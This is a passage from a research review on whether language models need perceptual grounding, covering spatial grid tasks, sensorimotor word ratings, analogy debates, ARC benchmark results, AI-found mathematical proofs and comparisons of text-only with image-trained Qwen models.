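In a harder task, the prompt followed the list with up to ten examples of a rule, such as matching each word to the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Lepori and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2, a text-only model. All four did poorly, with accuracy reaching only about 40% even on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates instead, some of them got more than 75% right on that grid. So those models could learn the rule, but they couldn't apply it to a layout they had worked out themselves. Lepori and colleagues call information inert if researchers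 can read it from the activations but it plays no part in the answer, and deployable if it does.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test in which each point on a hidden 4 × 4 grid had four different words, so the model had to work out which words shared a point. Given a long enough list, the model assigned higher scores to words from neighbouring points than to other words. This fits Lepori and colleagues' results, because here too the model only had to predict the next word, as it was trained to do.

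GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models tested with coordinates in the prompt got nearly everything right, so the rule wasn't the problem for them either. These were leading models in 2025, and later ones may do better.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the three Gemma models all show this failure even though they take images, so training on images was not enough to get them to use these layouts.

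### Do models describe things as people do?

Psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of words, so researchers can compare models with people directly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven of these, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't concern any particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

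Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with people's ratings at least as well as one person's ratings agree with another's. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement cases. When the researchers compared how all the words are arranged relative to one another, instead of taking one feature at a time, the two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement. Only the OpenAI models, therefore, clearly did worse on movement than on the senses.

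GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, mostly on features related to sight. How closely a feature is related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in the size of the gain, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. This suggests that images help, but the newer model in each pair probably also differed in size, data and later training.

A follow-up shows that the gap can shrink without new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of the senses and movements that go with English words. They compared which words people rated alike with which words the model rated alike, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.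 The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model got better at rating movement too. Training on a question-and-answer task gave much smaller gains.

Training on written ratings of a few thousand words can't give a model a sense of smell. Either the model had already learned much of what the ratings describe from text and only needed to learn how to express it on the scale, or it picked up the raters' general habits. Both explanations suggest that Xu and colleagues did not measure a fixed limit. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, yet before the extra training its ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08), so training on images had not been enough to make them agree.

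Ratings are also a limited test, because people can know how much an experience matters to others without having it themselves, as the early-blind Dutch speakers did with sight.

Asking a model to rate a feature also tells it which feature to consider. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) instead tested whether models pick up features that a sentence only implies. For example, a sentence about an eagle in the sky implies that its wings are spread, while one about an eagle in a nest implies that they are folded. The study measured whether a model's vector for a sentence was closer to the vector for the matching picture than to the vector for a mismatched one. ImageBind, a model trained on images, sound and text, was sensitive to implied shape and colour, but not to size, orientation or loudness. People may not be sensitive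 to implied orientation either, since a study across 18 languages found no convincing effect.

*The Grounding Gap* compares 21 models with people on two kinds of task: listing whatever comes to mind and giving ratings. In the first listing task, which followed an earlier German study with people, models gave four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into those about sensing and moving, feelings, social life, and mere verbal association, then checked whether models gave each kind of answer for the same words as people did. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. In a second listing task, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. The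 models were much more like one another than like people.

In the rating task, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. So models have much of the information and can use it when asked for it, but what they produce unprompted differs from what people produce.

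This probably matters little for a proof, where each step has to follow logically regardless of what comes to mind first. It could matter more for finding analogies, because the features that come to mind determine which comparisons anyone tries, but the listing task doesn't test that.

Later training on graded answers seems to account for only part of the difference. Models without this training were somewhat closer to people, and one version of Qwen3 reached 0.45 in the listing task. *The Grounding Gap* also compared Qwen3 models of two sizes with their image-trained counterparts. In the listing task, the image-trained versions scored 0.02 and 0.10 lower. In the rating task, the larger image-trained model scored 0.52, compared with 0.70 for its text-only counterpart.

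The models in these pairs are more closely matched than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they may also differ in their data and later training. Their results point the opposite way from Xu and colleagues'. Both findings could hold if image training brings a model's ratings closer to people's only for how things look, which is a narrow range of features.

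## Analogy, relational reasoning and mathematics in language models

A model that describes concepts differently from people may still reason well with them, and analogy and mathematics are good tests of this. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a language model could really solve letter puzzles. By the end of 2026, models had settled several famous problems about the geometry of space.

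### What makes something an analogy

In her influential structure-mapping theory (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defined an analogy as a pairing of the things in a familiar situation with the things in an unfamiliar one, so that relations in the first also hold in the second, whether or not the things look alike. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, give the example of a student who hears that electric current is like water flowing through a pipe. Wires contain no water, but a narrow pipe holds back water much as resistance holds back current, so the student can guess what a thin wire will do. Gentner also argued that people prefer analogies whose relations are connected to one another, usually through cause and effect, to ones made of isolated matches.

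A well-known story analogy comes from experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak around 1980. A general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the enemy has laid mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general sends small groups down all the roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. The reader then has to help a doctor destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither.

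| The general | The doctor |
|---|---|
| fortress | tumour |
| army | rays |
| mines that a large force sets off | healthy tissue that strong rays destroy |
| small groups on many roads | weak rays from many directions |
| the groups meet at the fortress | the rays meet at the tumour |

The answer, in the bottom rows, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. The hospital and the army look nothing alike, so a reader could not match them by appearance.

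Letter-string puzzles present a relation without a story. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", what does "i j k" change to? Most people say "i j l" because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". "Replace the last letter with d" also fits the example, but it copies a surface detail and gives "i j d".

Researchers can make the puzzle less familiar by inventing an alphabet. If the order is m, q, a, t, z and "m q a" changes to "m q t", then by the same rule "q a t" changes to "q a z". A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer "q a u". Because the rule hasn't changed, a system should solve the new puzzle if it has learned the relation, but not if it has only seen many ordinary alphabets.

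### A dispute about letters

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022, journal version 2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave several kinds of puzzles to GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Without worked examples, GPT-3 matched or beat people on several of them, including letter strings and a written version of a standard intelligence test that uses patterns in a grid. The researchers concluded that training on text had produced a general, humanlike ability to reason by analogy.

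Others doubted it, because the ordinary alphabet and puzzles like these appear all over the internet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), argued that the experiments could not establish a general ability. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced a way to test for one with counterfactual tasks, which keep the procedure of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base nine, which carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 and three other models beat random guessing on most of these tasks but did worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggests that part of their skill was tied to familiar conditions.

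Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then applied the idea to letter-string analogies by reordering the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also tested story analogies and found that the order of the answer options affected the GPT models' choices but not people's.

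Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). To find the letter two places after t in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to count along a list, and language models of the time counted badly. When the researchers let a model write and run code to do the counting, it did much better on the altered alphabets. In their view, the model had understood the relation and its errors came from the counting.

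The reply is partly persuasive, since a model has to know which relation to apply before it can write code that applies it. But the people in these studies counted for themselves, so the code may have given the model an unfair advantage. The argument was also about GPT-4, and newer models provide better evidence.

Long and colleagues gave five models from 2026 the scrambled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used. The puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. The relevant letters were neighbours in the invented alphabet in half of the 1,200 puzzles and two places apart in the other half.

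| | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human score, and the change of alphabet hardly affected GPT-5.4. The weaker models' mistakes clustered in particular tasks. When the task was to find and correct the one letter out of order, with letters two places apart, Qwen3.8 got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Everyone worked with the same alphabet, so another ordering might change the ranking a little.

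Differences in image training are unlikely to explain much of this spread, because longer reasoning alone raised one model's score by about ten points. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the puzzles with neighbouring letters when set to reason briefly and 99.2% when set to reason for longer. The results on invented alphabets show that the best models can now apply a relation to symbols in an order they have never seen, an ability Lewis and Mitchell found missing in 2024.

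### Puzzles on coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) leaves much more room for spatial thinking than rows of letters do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the exact result for a new grid. In one puzzle of this type, a grid contains several shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only the knowledge of objects, number and simple geometry that people have very early in life.

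People see the puzzles as pictures, but models usually get them as text, with each colour replaced by a digit and the grid written out row by row. If 2 stands for red, a vertical red line in a grid three cells wide becomes a 2 in every third position. A model has to work out from the digits that these cells lie under one another, which a person sees at once.

For years language models did very badly at this. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), recalled that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, had already prepared a harder version. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds for one in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026).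 Ordinary people can solve puzzles from both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public.

The third version, from March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on all three versions, of which these are a selection:

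| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (31 July) | 89.0% | 61.4% | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (October) | 22.7% | 1.9% | – |

The DeepSeek V4 Flash row is the most useful for the question of grounding, because DeepSeek released this model before it added a version that takes images. This text-only model solves about nine in ten puzzles in the first version of ARC, which Chollet designed around the way people see objects. People average about 64% on a somewhat easier set. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a vision-language model, does far worse than DeepSeek's model, so image training does not guarantee success.

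#### The same puzzles as pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models saw the same puzzles as digits and as pictures. With digits, o3 got 77.1% right, slightly more than the 73% that people had scored with pictures. With pictures, o3 got 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% with digits to 4.2% with pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%.

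All three models had been trained on images, but they did much worse when given pictures, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. When o3 could write and run Python code, it used image-processing software to measure the picture, and its score rose to 29.2%.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and found that correct answers sometimes relied on unintended rules. In one puzzle the solution is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude instead sorted the least frequent colours by their code numbers and took the second, which happened to be right even though the numbers were arbitrary labels. When the grids were presented as digits, about 27% of o3's correct answers relied on a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. Some of that gap may come from the format, since nobody has checked whether people who saw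 only digits would take the same shortcuts.

When the puzzles were given as pictures, accuracy alone instead made the models' reasoning look worse than it was. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. The models often found the intended rule but failed to read or reproduce the cells.

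Pictures still seem to help models notice some patterns, though text-only models solve most of the puzzles without them. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that pictures convey the overall layout of a grid well but lose the exact cells, and proposes using pictures and text together. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that tried several formats on each puzzle. On at least five puzzles, only the attempts with pictures produced the right answer. In early experiments, slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because the model treated an exact picture as data and went through it cell by cell.

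It is debatable how much ARC tests abstract reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC puzzles test perceptual analogy, and that much higher reasoning depends on concepts people build with language, such as natural selection or a random variable. The puzzles also seldom draw on everyday experience. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of grid puzzles built on real-world ideas, was inspired by an ARC puzzle that makes sense as flowing water. Its developers found only one other such puzzle in the public sets. A high ARC score is therefore good evidence that a system can reason about relations on a grid, but weak evidence that it knows what people learn from physical experience, such as pouring water.

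#### Games that models turn into algebra

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the third version, The Decoder reported. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder, it did this partly by translating the games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes in a shorthand it invented. It recorded, for instance, that on turn 5 the player stood at (24,20), carried nothing and faced west. It also listed the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the games. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median for the people who finished that level. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions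 to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

The score depends on the software around the model. Astra got 99.9% when the software kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it kept only the notes the model chose to write. A person playing the game would remember their own reasoning too, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim they resemble the open-endedness of the real world.

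Astra's notes are relevant to how a system could do spatial tasks without seeing as people do. The system could represent a position as a pair of numbers, a turn as a change of direction, and a plan as a sequence of changes to these numbers. If most spatial problems can be handled this way, a lack of spatial intuition is less of an obstacle than it seems, and mathematics shows how widely the method applies.

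### Proofs about points, waves and spheres

Mathematics is the hardest test of abstract reasoning because every step of a proof has to be right, and a new proof can't be copied. Geometry is the hardest part of that test for a system that has never perceived space.

The first striking result came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, for points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only barely faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than that. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, puts the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which compounds without limit.

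The Decoder reports that the model answered this question about dots on a page with algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, rather than with geometry. Symmetries inside such a system translate into dense patterns of points. These tools have been standard in number theory for decades, but the mathematicians involved had considered it far-fetched to use them on a basic problem in the plane. Not all of the ideas were new. The mathematician Melanie Wood pointed out in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ones were already in the literature and had not been credited.

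In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The conjecture concerns waves that focus, like ripples running inwards to a point. It says that extreme peaks can't last, so the wave is typically far less concentrated than at its worst moment. Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the main step as constructing a new auxiliary equation. The model found the proof on 18 October. By the next day the proof had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result a week later.

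Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is easier to picture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one pointing in every direction. Abram Besicovitch showed a century ago that such a set in the plane can have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture is that these sets are still large in Hausdorff dimension, which measures how thoroughly a set fills the space around it at fine scales. In three-dimensional space, for instance, every Kakeya set should have dimension three. Guth, a mathematician who has written a survey of the problem, explains that the Kakeya conjecture follows from Elias Stein's conjecture in the study of waves. Stein's conjecture in turn follows from local smoothing. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

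On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball has two dimensions, because two coordinates fix a position on it, and the four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent with four coordinates. Mathematicians compare spaces by looking for a map that pairs each point of one with a point of the other. If the map is continuous in both directions, the two spaces have the same topology. If it is also smooth in both directions, they have the same smooth structure.

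GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to illustrate the difference between being topologically the same and being smoothly the same. The function pairs the points of one line with the points of another, continuously both ways. But its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero, so the map is not smooth both ways. The lines are still smoothly the same, because the map y = x is smooth both ways. An exotic sphere is topologically the same as the ordinary one but not smoothly the same, so proving that a sphere is exotic requires ruling out every map between the two that is smooth both ways. The usual method is to calculate something that must match for the two spheres if such a map exists, and to show that it doesn't match.

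The OpenAI model did this in two ways. One relies on counting the solutions of certain equations from physics, and a Lean proof confirms it. The other uses a method that the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, which adapts tools for studying knots to four-dimensional spaces. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) illustrates the method with orange surfaces whose edges form red loops. Nobody can see four dimensions, but people who work on them still draw what they can, and the model used a method that its inventors had drawn.

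A language model has also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a way of describing the sphere with complex numbers that mathematicians had sought since 1947, as Quanta Magazine reported. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems for one day in October. About 63% were complete solutions and 42% came with a Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three of the results and repaired fourteen. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly building general arguments, not just searching for odd cases.

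### Whether these models learned from pictures

OpenAI attributes the exotic-sphere papers to an unnamed internal model, and outsiders can learn little from its public releases. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October results came with the prompts. OpenAI's general models accept images, and *Introducing GPT-5* advertised gains in visual perception as early as 2025. The internal models were probably trained on images too, so their proofs can't show what a model trained on text alone could do.

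No photograph shows an exotic sphere, so any help from images would have been indirect, perhaps through a better general sense of shape. To find out whether geometry is possible without that help, we have to look at systems that certainly had no access to images.

DeepSeek has built several models that write mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, writes proofs in Lean and solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek trained it partly with feedback from a second model that finds faults in proofs, and rewarded it for finding and fixing faults in its own work. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is gold-medal standard. One of the five was a geometry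 problem about two intersecting circles. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120.

A strong student normally starts an olympiad geometry problem by drawing the figure. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved such a problem without ever having been given a figure, which is direct evidence against the claim that an AI system needs image training to reason at this level in geometry. Olympiad geometry is still far from research mathematics.

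Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry had already done something similar in January 2024. A deduction program used fixed rules to work out everything that followed from the given facts, and when it got stuck, a small language model proposed an addition to the diagram. For example, the deduction program might fail to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC whose sides AB and AC are equal. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

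People often find the extra points a geometry proof needs by looking at the drawing. AlphaGeometry's language model found them as strings of symbols, with no picture. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist and 10 for the best earlier program.

### Systems that never read human writing

A supporter of grounding can reply that DeepSeek's models had indirect grounding from the people who wrote their training text, so their success doesn't show that a system could do the same without any grounding. The same reply applies to evidence from mathematicians born blind, since they learn from sighted authors. Answering it would take a system trained on no human text, because even a better text-only model would still learn from human authors.

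AlphaGeometry comes close to learning geometry without spatial grounding. Its language model learned from 100 million synthetic examples and no human-written proofs. To make the examples, software generated random geometric premises, deduced what followed from them, and worked backwards to find which extra points each proof had needed. People supplied the rules of deduction and definitions of terms like "midpoint", but no descriptions of what anything looks like. Any knowledge that came from human eyesight could therefore reach AlphaGeometry only through those rules and definitions.

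AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, inherited even less. It was given the rules of a board game but no human games or strategy books, and it learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. After each game it adjusted a neural network to predict the winner and the moves its search had chosen. Within a day it could beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go.

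AlphaZero had some advantages that a text-only model lacks. Its input was the board laid out as a grid, and its network treated neighbouring squares as neighbours. It also made moves and received the results, so it had something like direct grounding within chess. It is therefore strong evidence that a system can reach superhuman play without human text or contact with physical things, but it does not show that a system could do so without feedback from the game.

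The same method has produced new mathematics. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, by playing a single-player game. The standard method for 4 × 4 matrices, from 1969, takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47 in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Nothing in the problem can be seen or touched, and AlphaTensor was not trained on any text about it. But its designers chose the problem and turned it into a game, and choosing and reformulating problems is a large part of the work in mathematics.

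ARC offers a rougher check on how much human text contributes. In 2025, ARC Prize gave awards to two systems trained without any. CompressARC, which had no pretraining and trained only on the puzzle at hand, solved between 20% and 34% of the first version of ARC and about 4% of the second. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, solved about 45% and 8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was trained on an enormous amount of text, solved 89.0% and 61.4%. Some of this difference may come from concepts that people built with their senses and wrote down. The rest may come from DeepSeek's far larger size and its training in general reasoning, and these scores can't separate the two.

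Self-play needs clear rules and a definite winner. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can accept or reject a proof regardless of who wrote it. A system that started with Lean's rules and no human writing would still have to discover which questions were worth asking. The OpenAI models never faced that problem. They were given Sogge's conjecture, and for one of the exotic-sphere proofs they had a method that Morrison and colleagues had spent years developing.

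## What image training changes in reasoning over text

DeepSeek's mathematical models show that a model can solve olympiad geometry without image training, but not whether image training would have helped. Researchers test this by giving a text-only model and its image-trained version the same questions in words and comparing the scores. Image training raised scores by more than 30 points on some tests, left them unchanged on others, and sometimes lowered them.

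### What a matched pair can isolate

Most developers build a vision-language model from an already trained language model. They attach a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, and train the combined system on questions about pictures. Alibaba has published text-only and image-trained versions of several generations of its Qwen models, so most of the evidence comes from Qwen.

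In an early comparison, which Chalmers cited in 2023, GPT-4 scored nearly the same on exams with and without vision. But an exam total combines many skills, so a gain in one could cancel a loss in another. Later studies use narrower tests and models that anyone can run.

These comparisons still have three weaknesses. One is that the extra training an image-trained model receives is partly practice in other skills. For example, *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained image models on about 47,000 examples, of which 30.5% were mathematics problems and 30% science questions. A model trained on geometry problems with diagrams practises geometry as well as interpreting images. Qwen2.5-VL's training ended with a stage on long videos, which also gave it practice with long inputs.

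Image training can also damage a model's existing skills, because it adjusts the parameters that hold them. Earlier researchers found worse mathematical reasoning in some models of the LLaVA type, an early open design for vision-language models, while another team reported gains in mathematics and coding. A result of no change could therefore mean that a benefit and some damage cancelled out.

Finally, the two models may differ in more than image training. Alibaba has not fully disclosed what it trained Qwen3 on, and the image-trained version may have had different later training too. Image training can also partly amount to more text training. Li and colleagues point out that most training on picture questions rewards only the final answer, so a model can often earn the reward by guessing from the wording and ignoring the picture.

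### Questions about space, asked in words

Guo and colleagues' spatial test, which turned scenes into written descriptions, included several pairs. So did *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026). The two groups share several members, so their results are not fully independent.

Yang and colleagues gave models thousands of text descriptions of turning on the spot, with two to five turns each. For example, you face a lamp, turn right by 90 degrees and see a door, turn left by 180 degrees and see a desk, then turn right by 90 degrees, so you are facing the lamp again. The models had to name the object in front of you at the end, or answer "unknown" if you had not faced that way before. People got every question right.

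| Test | Models | Text-only | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described scenes (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 72B | 42.57% | 45.45% |
| | Qwen3, 8B | 37.91% | 42.10% |
| | Qwen3, 8B, reasoning first | 45.04% | 45.66% |
| Turning on the spot (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.89% | 48.67% |
| | Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.84% | 59.84% |
| | Qwen3, 4B, reasoning first | 44.77% | 43.11% |
| | Qwen3, 8B | 41.02% | 59.21% |
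| | Qwen3, 32B | 53.08% | 69.98% |
| | Qwen3, 32B, reasoning first | 57.99% | 96.55% |

(The B stands for billions of parameters.)

Image training raised scores on the described scenes by three or four points when the models answered immediately. Guo and colleagues suggest that training on millions of images builds knowledge of spatial relations into the part of the model that handles language. But when the 8B models could write out their reasoning first, the gain from image training shrank to 0.6 points. Writing out its reasoning raised the text-only model's score by about seven points, more than image training did.

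The two pairs also improved on different kinds of question. The image-trained 72B model scored five points higher on navigation questions, but almost the same on questions about geometry and changes of viewpoint (53.47% against 53.23%). The 8B pair showed a gain of more than six points on geometry and less than one on navigation. If images taught models one general spatial skill, we would expect both pairs to improve on the same kinds of question.

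Yang and colleagues conclude that image-trained models consistently outperform text-only ones, but their figures include exceptions. The text-only Qwen2.5-32B beat its image-trained counterpart by 13 points, and it beat every image-trained model that answered immediately except Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The largest gain in the table is also hard to interpret. When the text-only Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it scored 81.32% on problems with two turns but only 39.32% on problems with five, below the 56.18% it scored on five-turn problems when it answered immediately. Yang and colleagues limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens, so the text-only model may have run out of tokens on the five-turn problems. The image-trained version scored 95.82% on those problems under the same limit. It may understand turning better, or it may just reason more briefly.

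The task requires no picture. If the four possible directions are numbered from 0 to 3, a quarter turn to the right adds one and a quarter turn to the left subtracts one, and after 3 the count starts again at 0. In the example, the directions are 0, 1, 3 and 0. Yang and colleagues also improved performance by training only the small fraction of a model's components that mattered most for the task, which suggests that practice with text can teach this skill too.

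### How pictures can break a bad habit

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why image training might help with text. It starts from a surprising result on a text-only task. Models read a list of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and "Orange is liked by John", then answered questions such as where the person who likes oranges lives. Image-trained Qwen models did better than their text-only versions, especially on long lists. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0% right and Qwen3-8B got 62.6%.

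To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a similar task. A typical problem lists coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), then assigns an item to each shape ("the circle is item A, the triangle is item B"), and the model must name the item that goes with red. Training problems had at most eight shapes. The model learned to solve these perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% on longer lists.

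They then trained the same model on the same task with pictures of the shapes in place of the first list, and later on a mix of one-fifth picture problems and four-fifths text problems. The training problems still had at most eight shapes each. Afterwards, the model got 69.5% right on long, text-only lists.

The difference lies in what researchers call binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. The small model could do this in two ways:

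- **By position.** Red is in the first pair on the list. Item A's shape is also in the first pair. So the answer is item A.
- **By content.** Red goes with the circle, and the circle goes with item A. So the answer is item A.

Both methods work on short lists, but only the second works at any length. The first breaks down on longer lists because a model that has never seen more than eight pairs hasn't learned to handle "the ninth pair". In a picture, a red circle can appear anywhere and there is no first or second shape, so a model has to match by content instead of position. When Buzeta and colleagues brought back the text problems, the model kept matching by content.

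They confirmed the change using pairs of problems designed so that relying on position and relying on content would give different answers. They copied internal activity from the model's run on one problem into its run on the other and recorded the resulting answer. The model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position, and the model trained on pictures relied mostly on content. Qwen models shifted in the same direction on this test. In Qwen3, the ratio of content to position was 1.82 for the text-only version and 2.46 for the image-trained one. The shift was much smaller in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

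Image training helps partly, but not only, by getting the model used to longer inputs, since a picture takes up many tokens. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by scattering meaningless tokens among the text pairs. This alone raised accuracy on long lists from 37.2% to 57.5%, an increase about three-fifths as large as the one from pictures. Combining pictures with meaningless tokens raised accuracy to 83.6%.

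This is good evidence that image training can improve reasoning over text, but weak evidence that the improvement comes from grounding. The pictures helped because their layout was unpredictable, not because they contained facts that the text lacked, and varied text might have the same effect. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that ordinary writing already has some of this effect, since large text-only models use a mixture of the two methods. A model trained on all kinds of prose is less likely to depend on position than one trained on a single rigid format.

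### Counting shapes from coordinates

A different test showed no benefit. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) designed a task meant to be easy with a picture and hard without one. They generated short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one side at a time, and shuffled the order so that a shape's four sides could be far apart in the program. Given either the program or the finished picture, a model had to count the shapes of each kind, and its answer was marked correct only if both counts were right.

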